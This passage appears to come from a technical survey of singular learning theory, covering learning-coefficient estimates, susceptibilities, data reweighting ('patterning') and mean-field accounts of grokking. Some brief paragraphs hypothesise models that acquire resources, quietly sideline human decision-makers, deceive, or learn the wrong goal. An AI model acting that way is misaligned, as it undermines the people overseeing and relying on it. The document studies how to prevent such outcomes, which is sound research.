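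Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and divided it into five stages, with boundaries wherever it leveled off. They then looked for changes in the model that happened at the same times.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use token positions |
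| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It relies on the previous-token heads from LM3, which give each position information about the token before it. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of a Harry Potter book. The model's vocabulary splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and during LM3 and LM4 the model got better at completing the name once it had appeared in the text.

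Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' training runs, each with a different random seed, so they are unlikely to be just noise in the estimates. But their boundaries depend on how much the curve is smoothed and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Finding the boundaries first and then searching for matching changes is also a fairly lenient test, since a model in training is always changing in some way. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't claim to have shown that the geometry causes the changes.

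They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC estimate fell while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This matters for alignment because ordinary test scores would have shown only the improvement. The falling LLC was a sign that something was changing, but they needed separate tests to find out what. Two standard measures of curvature, the sum of the loss's second derivatives and the largest curvature in any direction, revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

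The language model's LLC also fell during LM3. SLT has no full explanation for these declines. In the usual account, more data moves the posterior to a solution with lower loss and higher λ, as with solutions A and B earlier. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but the theory doesn't predict when this will happen.

### Measuring individual attention heads

A single number for a whole network gives little information about which part of it is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) introduced two refinements of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC uses SGLD to vary only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

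In the same kind of two-layer transformer, attention heads that did similar jobs had similar LLC curves over training. Clustering the heads by these curves alone grouped them by function. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many token sequences had higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching. This is consistent with interpreting λ as a description length.

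Wang and colleagues also used the LLC to make a prediction they could test. The model had two induction heads with nearly equal LLCs on the ordinary training data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, so they expected that head to specialize in patterns common in code. When they switched off each head in turn, the one with the higher LLC on code mattered more for predictions involving punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than the match between stages and behavior, because a different method confirmed a prediction they had already made from the LLC.

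Other refined measurements suggested that a group of first-layer heads memorized short sequences early in training and later began passing information to the second layer. Further tests by Wang and colleagues supported this and showed that one of the receiving heads needed the information to match nested brackets. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the absolute values, because nobody knows the true values for a transformer.

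Published LLC estimates go up to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and Urdshals and colleagues regard the link with compressibility as an independent check on estimates at that scale. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same sampling method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers, to estimate susceptibilities. These measure how a model's properties respond to changes in its training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the LLC estimator to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But detailed studies of how the LLC changes during training mostly cover small models, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, calls their validation so far preliminary.

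### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

The difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning matters less for the LLC itself than for the claim that training tends to find solutions with low free energy. The LLC describes the shape of the loss around a solution, regardless of how training reached it, and SGLD is only a tool for measuring the LLC.

Mingard and colleagues found support for this claim in experiments on small classifiers, and they concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias in these networks. However, they compared the end points of many training runs, which reveals little about the order of events within one run. SLT predicts phase transitions as the number of examples grows, while the stages in the small language model appeared as the number of training steps grew. Hoogland and colleagues describe this connection as an analogy. They cite earlier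 work on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), where both Bayesian inference and SGD went through sudden transitions visible in the LLC.

Theoretical work has mostly studied how SGD behaves near a single solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around an optimum instead of settling there, and that with suitable settings the parameter values it visits approximate a posterior distribution. The match is not exact, because SGD's noise has more structure than independent Gaussian noise.

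Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to account for some of the difference by modeling the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They found that, for reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. Their experiments on several models and data sets supported this.

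The evidence is much weaker for solutions that are far apart. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), training probably does not literally sample from the posterior, partly because of how long a sampler would take to explore the whole parameter space. This is a problem for Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' model of misalignment, since the aligned and misaligned solutions may be far apart. One solution could have lower free energy while gradient descent, from its particular starting point, reaches the other.

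### Sensitivity to sampler settings

The user's choices of step size, number of steps, β and γ can all affect the estimate. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't explore enough and λ̂ comes out too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors that push λ̂ up or make it overflow. A weak γ may let the sampler escape to a solution with lower loss, which can even make λ̂ negative. If γ is too strong, the sampler hardly moves, so λ̂ is too low. For the loss a² + b², setting γ to 2nβ halves the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues used a much higher temperature than the theory recommends. For their language model, nβ was only about 22, so their estimates describe the loss at a coarse resolution.

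*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how researchers choose sampler settings in practice. They try many combinations and reject those for which the loss spikes, doesn't level off, or levels off at different values in independent runs. This catches unstable samplers, but a stable sampler can still give inaccurate estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning, whereas RMSProp-SGLD tended to fail obviously.

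No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge for neural networks. Existing proofs typically require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient violates this condition when N is at least 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem. Sampling is usually defended on the grounds that most applications only need to know which of two values is higher. This is reasonable, and in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, RMSProp-SGLD preserved the order of the true values over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD did.

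Ji, Wang and Sun tested the method on the billion-parameter version of Pythia in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They intervened on its 144 attention heads and other components to find which ones help it match brackets, then compared these results with the local geometry. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighborhood of the trained network. Making γ large enough to prevent this left the samples almost unaffected by the loss.

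Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples inside a region where the predictions barely change. There the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and the estimate reduced to

λ̂ ≈ ½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ)

where μᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and s is the inverse temperature times the squared width of the region that the samples start from. A direction with sμᵢ = 99 adds 0.495 to the sum, while one with sμᵢ = 0.01 adds only 0.005. In effect, the estimate counts the directions whose curvature is above 1/s and multiplies by ½. Lowering the temperature raises s and brings more directions above the threshold. In Pythia the curvatures had no gap at which the count could settle, so it kept growing. An LLC estimate for such a model therefore has no meaning as an absolute number unless one also states the settings. Whether it reflects true singularities at all is a further question, which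 experiments on modular addition address more directly.

The rankings were more reliable, at least on the task for which Ji and colleagues had identified the components. LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Surprisingly, estimates from the standard sampler, which strays too far, tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unmatched bracket was, while none of the local measures did. These estimates may be a useful indicator of learning even where they fail to measure the quantity that SLT defines.

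## Choosing training data to select what a network learns

Developers try to align language models by adjusting the training data, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this will stay unreliable until someone understands the steps between data and behavior. In their account, the data determine the shape of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters), that shape determines which internal structures form during training, and those structures determine how the network behaves on new inputs.

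The first step is true by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. The second has some experimental support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers in which SGD approached a general solution and then moved to one that memorized the training data, with a higher estimated LLC. This matches how the posterior behaves as data accumulate. The third step is the least developed, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out the mathematics connecting structure to generalization.

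Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are especially worried about patterns that are pervasive in real-world data. Acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, for instance, so many kinds of training data may encourage it. A very capable model might also learn that humans are worse at making decisions, and start to sideline people without openly contradicting them. Deleting the offending examples may not be enough, because a single pattern can run through many examples, as Wang and Murfet point out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn both to "read" a network's structure and to "write" it by choosing the data. Later work has used one quantity, the susceptibility, for both.

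### Susceptibilities

In physics, magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetization changes as an external magnetic field gets stronger. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, treat a neural network as the material and a small change in its training data as the field. Let q be the original data distribution and q′ another one, such as computer code. The new data are a mixture, (1 − h)q + hq′, where h is the share that comes from q′. Let φ be an observable, meaning any number that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test set, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the posterior. The susceptibility of φ is

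χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0

where n is the number of examples and β the inverse temperature, as in the LLC estimator.

Retraining the network for every possible change in the data would be far too expensive. Fortunately, one set of posterior samples is enough. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, for parameters w. Mixing in a share h of new data adds hΔL(w) to the loss, so the posterior weight of w changes by a factor of e^(−nβhΔL(w)). For small h, this is about 1 − nβhΔL(w). The average of φ becomes

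(⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Taking the derivative and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

If the parameter settings that do relatively well on the new data also tend to have a high φ, adding more of that data will raise φ. SGLD samples the parameter settings near a trained network, as it does for the LLC.

We can check the linear formula on the earlier model f(x) = ax + bx². After training, the model predicted 3 at x = 2, but other solutions with a + b = 1 fit the training data equally well. Suppose the localized posterior spreads along this line of solutions, so that the prediction p at x = 2 has a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance ½. If we then mix in a share h of a new example, f(2) = 2, we get ΔL = (p − 2)², whose covariance with p is 1. With nβ = 100, the linear formula gives a fall of 100h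 in the mean prediction, while the exact fall is 100h/(1 + 100h).

| Share of the new example | Prediction at x = 2, linear formula | Prediction at x = 2, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 2.91 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | −7 | 2.09 |

The formula gets the direction right every time, but at 10% the size is far off. The prediction is so sensitive because only the new example constrains it at x = 2. Classical influence functions, an older way to estimate the effect of a training example, work poorly in this situation because they require the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this inverse doesn't exist for degenerate networks. Its alternative is also a posterior covariance.

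Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. For each of the 16 attention heads, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's parameters vary. Each change in the data gave more weight to one token in its context. Baker and colleagues analyzed the resulting large table of tokens and heads with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a table's rows vary most.

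The first component was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from the ends. The second separated the induction circuit (the induction heads and the earlier heads that feed them) from all the other heads, and it did so in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. This is impressive for a method that had no information about what the heads do. However, the second component accounted for less than 2% of the variance in each layer, and they could recognize the circuit because earlier experiments had identified it by switching heads off. It is less clear that anyone would notice an unknown circuit this way.

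### Clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for structure that nobody had identified in advance. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and found 510 clusters of tokens to which the attention heads responded similarly. The clusters often separated tokens that look the same but have different functions, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics, and grouped different tokens with the same function, such as the letters h, u and y when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

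The theoretical explanation is that the data contain underlying patterns, and each token follows its context because of some mixture of them. Gordon and colleagues proved that a token's susceptibilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns. Tokens that occur for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can compute the patterns, because that would require the full distribution of natural text, so any match between a cluster and a pattern remains a hypothesis.

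As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, many of which people can interpret. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a matching feature. The autoencoders came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model because none were available for the smaller model, which may have affected the match rate. They also caution against reading much into the figure, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The matches are decent evidence that those clusters are real, because the two methods are very different, but the other half of the clusters remain unexplained.

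Clusters from the small model stayed fairly coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, even though larger models presumably recognize more patterns. They suspect that sampling gets harder in higher dimensions, which would fit the problems that Ji and colleagues had with SGLD at the billion-parameter scale. Most of the clusters they describe concern punctuation, grammar, code and mathematical notation, which is expected in such a small model but far from finding anything like a goal.

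### Turning measurements into instructions

Wang and Murfet's idea, which they call patterning, is to run this analysis backwards. Let μ be a list of observables' posterior averages, and let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of different kinds of data. Leaving out factors of nβ, the definition of susceptibility gives

dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of data. Interpretability researchers use χ to find out which parts of a network respond to which data. A developer who wants a particular change dμ can instead solve for the data:

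dh = χ†dμ

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces dμ, or as close to it as possible. Suppose there is only one observable, and its susceptibility is 3 for one kind of text and 4 for another. Raising the second kind's weight by 0.25 would raise the observable by 1. The pseudo-inverse raises the two weights by 0.12 and 0.16 instead. This also raises the observable by 1 (3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16), but the Euclidean length of the change is 0.2 rather than 0.25.

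With many observables, χ splits into independent modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern of responses in the network, and has a strength σ. Moving the network by a given amount along a mode takes a change in the data proportional to 1/σ. Weakly coupled structures therefore need large changes, for which the linear formula is least reliable. If σ is zero, reweighting has no first-order effect along that mode. A small error in estimating a small σ also becomes a large error in 1/σ. *Patterning in Practice* warns that even a good estimate of χ can give a poor estimate of χ†.

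### Controlling the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. Baker and colleagues' second component pairs this circuit with a pattern in the data, a contrast between repeated sequences and word endings. The patterning rule is therefore to give more or less weight to tokens that show the induction pattern. Wang and Murfet scored each training token on this component and multiplied the loss of tokens that strongly showed the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens at the other end of the scale kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models for each of the four settings.

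Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0. They formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4, and attended more strongly to the right earlier tokens. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. However, every change to the weights made the models worse at predicting the original data, and suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

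Some of this is unsurprising, since a model that isn't trained to predict repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to. All the modified runs used susceptibilities to choose the tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simple search for repeated pairs would have worked as well. Such a search would certainly take less computation, since computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the computation for training grows roughly with the square of model size, while the computation for measuring a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to model size.

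### Choosing between two rules

Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem, because it involves two solutions that fit the training data equally well. It builds on *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained hundreds of small transformers on simple tasks of this kind. In this task, the model is given up to 40 parentheses and has to classify whether they are correctly nested, as in `(())`. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an incorrect order, such as `))((`.

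A model can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two totals are equal. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because the nesting rule correctly rejects them and the equal-count rule accepts them. When Li and colleagues trained models that differed in architecture, regularization and random seed, some learned the nesting rule and others learned the equal-count rule.

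Both rules have zero training loss, so according to singular learning theory the posterior should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to change the LLCs. Their matrix χ had one row for each rule and one column for each training example. To favor the nested rule, the target dμ was to lower its LLC and raise the other one. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the patterning rule reduces to

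dh ∝ χ_equal − χ_nested

so an example gets more weight if it raises the equal-count rule's LLC by more than the nested rule's.

They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training examples, averaging over the three models closest to each rule, and looked at the examples with the largest gaps. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. These were supposed to raise the nested rule's LLC.
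- "Almost equal" sequences have totals that differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones, as in `))()`. These were supposed to raise the equal-count rule's LLC.

Wang and Murfet then generated thousands of new sequences of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrectly nested examples in the training data. Both rules reject all of the new sequences, so the answers in the training data still fit both rules. They trained 100 new models on each version of the data. The last column shows the models' average accuracy on the omitted sequences.

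| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Raise the nested rule's LLC | As intended | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Raise the equal-count rule's LLC | Both fell, the nested rule's much further | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained on the "almost nested" data learned the equal-count rule, and the LLC measurements support the proposed explanation. The "almost equal" data also moved the models in the intended direction, but by making the nested rule simpler, whereas Wang and Murfet had intended to make the equal-count rule more complex.

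They suggest that the linear approximation may have broken down, which is plausible given the size of the changes. The "almost nested" data replaced 37% of the incorrectly nested examples, and the "almost equal" data replaced 67%. They also applied the patterning rule only loosely, by describing what the examples with the largest gaps had in common and writing programs to produce more like them. For the "almost equal" type, the most extreme examples were correctly nested sequences that they found hard to interpret, so they used the next most extreme group.

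A simpler explanation for both results may also be that each type of example makes one rule more useful during training. An "almost nested" sequence breaks no rule until its last two symbols, so a final count is an easy way to reject it. In an "almost equal" sequence, the totals are close, but closing parentheses often outnumber opening ones early on, which is easy to notice when checking the nesting. This explanation would also account for the fall in the nested rule's LLC. Susceptibilities were still useful for finding the examples, but someone who thought about the two rules might have found them too.

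The results are less encouraging if the nested rule represents what a developer wants and the equal-count rule is a shortcut. Pushing the models toward the shortcut worked every time, but models pushed toward the intended rule were still wrong on about half of the omitted sequences.

### Physical data and reward models

*Patterning* was limited to small models and synthetic tasks, and two later papers tested related methods in other settings. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), a 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The experimenters measured the susceptibility of the loss to density, counting only cells that had to be filled for a path to exist. This measurement predicted that sparser grids would make paths easier to learn. They then retrained the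 model with extra sparse grids or extra dense ones, and it learned faster with the sparse ones, as predicted.

They also tried measures that require less computation, which the induction experiment did not include. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient gave the same prediction. A comparison of two gradients came closer, but its sign changed twice while the model was learning about paths. This is some of the better evidence that susceptibilities provide information that simpler methods miss.

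In a second system, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to collision forces changed from positive to negative just as the model learned to handle collisions, while the susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. In both systems, the experimenters saw the useful signal only after choosing the right part of the data or network to measure, which they could do because they understood the physics.

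*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) is the largest test so far, with a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers, and they tend to give higher scores to long answers with a lot of formatting. The experimenters used a benchmark in which each item has a correct and an incorrect answer. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in easy items and incorrect in hard ones. They chose a target that would raise the loss on easy items and lower it on hard ones, calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and retrained the model.

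Accuracy on hard items rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs, comparable to the best result from a rival method. Accuracy on easy items fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The new model relied less on style, but on average it was no better at recognizing correct answers. The same data weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a model from another family, so they probably capture something about the data and not just about one network.

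The method also severely reduced accuracy on easy items about requests that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The experimenters traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Reducing the preference for long answers had also reduced the preference for answering at all. They could find the cause because the method attaches each weight to a specific training pair, an advantage over methods that edit a network directly. But they noticed the problem only because the benchmark happened to include such requests.

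The linear formula gave the experimenters little more than a direction. They chose the target and the strength of the change by trying many combinations, and the linear approximation was not guaranteed to hold at the strengths they used. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and a negative weight has no direct meaning in ordinary training. The experimenters worked around this by swapping the better and worse answers in those pairs, which is not equivalent to using a negative weight.

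### From parentheses to goals

Wang and Murfet hope that patterning could eventually prevent a model from learning the wrong goal. In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", so the posterior may favor it even though it earns less reward. Patterning might find training examples that make the corner policy more complex. They emphasize that nobody has done this.

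The parentheses experiment depended on conditions that are unlikely to hold for goals. Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance, had trained models that followed each of them, and had a test that could distinguish the models. A developer in that position could more easily add the omitted sequences to the training data. Likewise, the obvious remedy for the cheese problem is to change where the cheese is placed during training. Patterning would be most valuable when nobody can specify the situations in which a good and a bad model would differ, but then it is also hard to know which models to measure.

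Wang and Murfet suggest that one way around this is to require that no component of a network respond to patterns of deception in its data. This would remove the need for a known deceptive model for comparison, but it would require a good collection of deceptive patterns and the assumption that a network without such responses would not deceive anyone. The requirement might also remove something useful, since a model could presumably need to understand deception to recognize it in others. None of the experiments tested this kind of target.

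Susceptibilities are estimated by sampling around one trained network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), an outside critique, objects that this does not show whether a response would be reproducible if training continued. The retraining experiments partly answer this, since the main effects appeared across many runs. But they mostly confirmed the direction of a change in behavior, not its size, and in the "almost equal" case the LLC of the targeted rule moved in the wrong direction.

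In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine much of the data it learns from, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list as an open challenge. Reweighting the data changes the agent, which then produces different data that change it again. The rule dh = χ†dμ assumes the developer sets the data, and none of these experiments included such feedback.

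## Modular addition as a test of two physical theories

Ji and colleagues' experiments left open whether LLC estimates reflect true singularities. The question is hard to answer in a language model, because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. Addition modulo a prime is an easier case, because small networks can learn it and researchers understand the algorithm they learn. Both SLT and mean-field theory, a physics method for systems with many interacting parts, make predictions about this case. Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, argues that mean-field theory gives the better account.

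### Grokking

Addition modulo p wraps around like the hours on a clock. If p = 97, then 60 + 50 = 13. Experimenters usually train a network on some of the 97² = 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. In a common design, each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first number and another for every possible second number. It adds the two weights for the given pair and squares the sum. The network has p outputs, one for each possible answer.

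These networks often learn the training pairs quickly but still fail on the test pairs. Much later, when training accuracy is already near 100%, test accuracy suddenly rises. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, networks trained on half the pairs for p = 97 improved fastest on the test pairs around epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

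The networks that generalize use waves. Suppose a hidden unit's weight is cos(ωx + φ) for the first number x and cos(ωy + ψ) for the second number y, where ω is 2π/p times a whole number. Squaring their sum produces the term

2 cos(ωx + φ) cos(ωy + ψ) = cos(ω(x + y) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(x − y) + φ − ψ)

The first part on the right depends only on x + y, and adding p to the sum doesn't change it. If the unit's weight to answer z is cos(ωz + φ + ψ), then averaging over many units with different phases gives ½cos(ω(x + y − z)), which is largest when z is the correct answer. The other terms mostly cancel because their phases vary from unit to unit. Combining several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more clearly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls this majority voting.

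This explains how the weights work, but not why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier work had not fully answered that question for gradient-based training. Mean-field theory offers an answer for Bayesian learning.

### Mean-field theory

Mean-field theory treats each neuron as a small part of a large background. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction by Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, compares a neuron to a bakery in an economy. The economy affects the bakery, but one bakery closing hardly affects the economy. In a very wide network, the other neurons form the background that determines the probability distribution of each neuron's weights. Those neurons follow the same distribution, so it has to reproduce the background it depends on.

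In the standard limit of an infinitely wide network, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values and only the output layer learns much. Networks in this limit are equivalent to a classical method called Gaussian process regression, and Vaintrob and Greenspan report that on modular addition they only memorize the training data. In the mean-field limit, the penalty on large weights grows with the width, which forces the hidden neurons to adapt to the task.

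Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, applied the mean-field approach to modular addition. Let ρ be the fraction of the target function still missing from the network's average output, so that ρ = 1 means it has learned nothing. The calculation goes in a circle:

1. Guess ρ.
2. Find the distribution of one neuron's weights. A wave with squared amplitude r at a given frequency has a probability proportional to e^(−P·s(r)), where P is the prime and s(r) = r − uρ²r² + (c/3)r³.
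3. Average over this distribution to get κ, which measures how strongly the neurons together represent the target.
4. Calculate the missing fraction, σ²/(κ + σ²), where σ² is the amount of noise. If it differs from the guess, start again with a new guess.

The first term of s is the usual penalty on large weights. The second rewards waves that reduce the remaining error, and its strength u is proportional to 1/σ⁴. The third is a penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the calculation manageable. They found similar behavior with a more natural penalty, but only approximately.

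The symmetries of modular addition made it unnecessary to assume that the weights would be waves. Shifting either input only shifts the answer, and this symmetry separates the problem into frequencies. Multiplying both inputs by the same nonzero factor multiplies the answer by that factor, and because the modulus P is prime, this makes all the nonzero frequencies equivalent.

The formula for s also shows why the change is abrupt. Rubin and colleagues set c to 0.0001. While uρ² is below 0.01, s has only one minimum, at r = 0, and neurons have no strong waves. As uρ² increases further, a second minimum appears, and at uρ² ≈ 0.0115 it is as low as the first. Because s is multiplied by the large number P, neurons go from almost never having strong waves to having them with substantial probability.

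But once some neurons specialize in waves, ρ falls, which makes specializing less advantageous for the rest. The two minima therefore stay nearly equal in depth over a range of σ², with some neurons at each. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapor under compression, where droplets form gradually because each one relieves some of the pressure. In their calculation with 1,000 neurons and P = 401, this mixed phase began at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ended at σ² ≈ 0.175, while ρ fell from about 1 to 0.7. Below σ² ≈ 0.175, all the neurons specialized.

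This is a satisfying explanation of why waves appear suddenly, but it leaves out part of what people usually mean by grokking. The calculation uses all P² pairs, leaving none for testing. The transition also happens as the noise falls, not as training continues, so the theory doesn't explain the long delay.

Rubin and colleagues mainly tested trained networks on a different task, a linear function with a small cubic correction. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting with 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples. As the networks got larger, a sharp transition developed near σ² = 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. Before the transition, the weights increasingly matched the predicted distribution. Rubin and colleagues estimate that a network in the standard limit would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. For modular addition, they compared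 their solution with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, which had found the same waves. This is good evidence for the approach, but weaker than the exact experimental confirmation that Vaintrob describes for the modular addition results.

### Free energy per neuron

If the neurons are independent given the background, their free energies add. Suppose a random draw of one neuron's weights has a 1 in 10 chance of being acceptable. The chance that 1,000 independent draws are all acceptable is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the free energy is 1,000 × log 10 ≈ 2,303. Doubling the number of neurons would double the free energy.

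Vaintrob's essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* uses this to argue that SLT is one thermodynamic theory of learning among several. In the mean-field solution, the free energy comes from a very large number of neurons, each sampling from a broad distribution, rather than from the neighborhood of any singularity.

| | SLT | Mean-field theory |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to infinity | Number of examples, for a fixed network | Number of neurons |
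| Leading free energy term, apart from the loss | λ log n | Proportional to the number of neurons |
| Coefficient of that term | A rational number, set by the geometry of the best solutions | An integral over the distribution of a neuron's weights |

Mean-field theory is an idealization too. Rubin and colleagues' result for modular addition becomes exact when the number of neurons grows like P⁴, which is already about 8 million for P = 53. Some networks also depend on a few specialized neurons, which a theory of interchangeable neurons can't easily describe.

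However, infinite width doesn't have to make a network less capable. *Generalization and infinite width* describes a theorem by Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni about tasks with yes-or-no inputs. On these tasks, a network of moderate width can generalize from a moderate amount of data if and only if an infinitely wide one in the mean-field limit can. Here "moderate" means at most a fixed power of the number of inputs. The theorem covers Bayesian learning, and its bounds get much worse as networks get deeper.

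### Near-singularities and high dimension

Vaintrob accepts that SLT's free energy formula is correct for any fixed network with enough data, but objects first that exact singularities are fragile. The loss a²b² has λ = ½. Adding 10⁻⁶(a² + b²) makes a = b = 0 the only minimum, and the loss then rises quadratically in both directions, so λ = 1. An even smaller addition would have the same effect. Real networks have many sources of such small terms, such as the error when a network with smooth activation functions approximates a polynomial. Vaintrob therefore expects most real losses to be regular in the infinite-data limit, apart from small corrections due to symmetries of the architecture.

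But this example also shows why the objection isn't decisive in practice. The extra term makes the loss fully quadratic only at heights below about 10⁻¹², so λ = 1 appears only with more than about a trillion examples. With 10,000 examples, the two losses have almost the same volume of good parameters, and the singular one is a good model of the other. Vaintrob says the useful question is when a singular approximation describes learning at realistic amounts of data.

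The second objection is that SLT fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples go to infinity, whereas real networks may have more parameters than examples. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee SLT's prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob calls the theorem "true but boring" for realistic models, but acknowledges that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic.

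In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob looks for this problem in a case that should suit SLT. A network with one input, 128 tanh units and 256 parameters has to learn to output zero. Its output is a sum of increasingly complicated patterns, each typically much weaker than the last. With n examples, patterns whose squared strength is well below 1/n hardly affect the posterior. The number of patterns that matter grows roughly like (log n)², so Vaintrob expected λ̂ to grow at that rate instead of staying constant. The free energy would then grow like (log n)³ instead of log n. A sampling experiment agreed with this.

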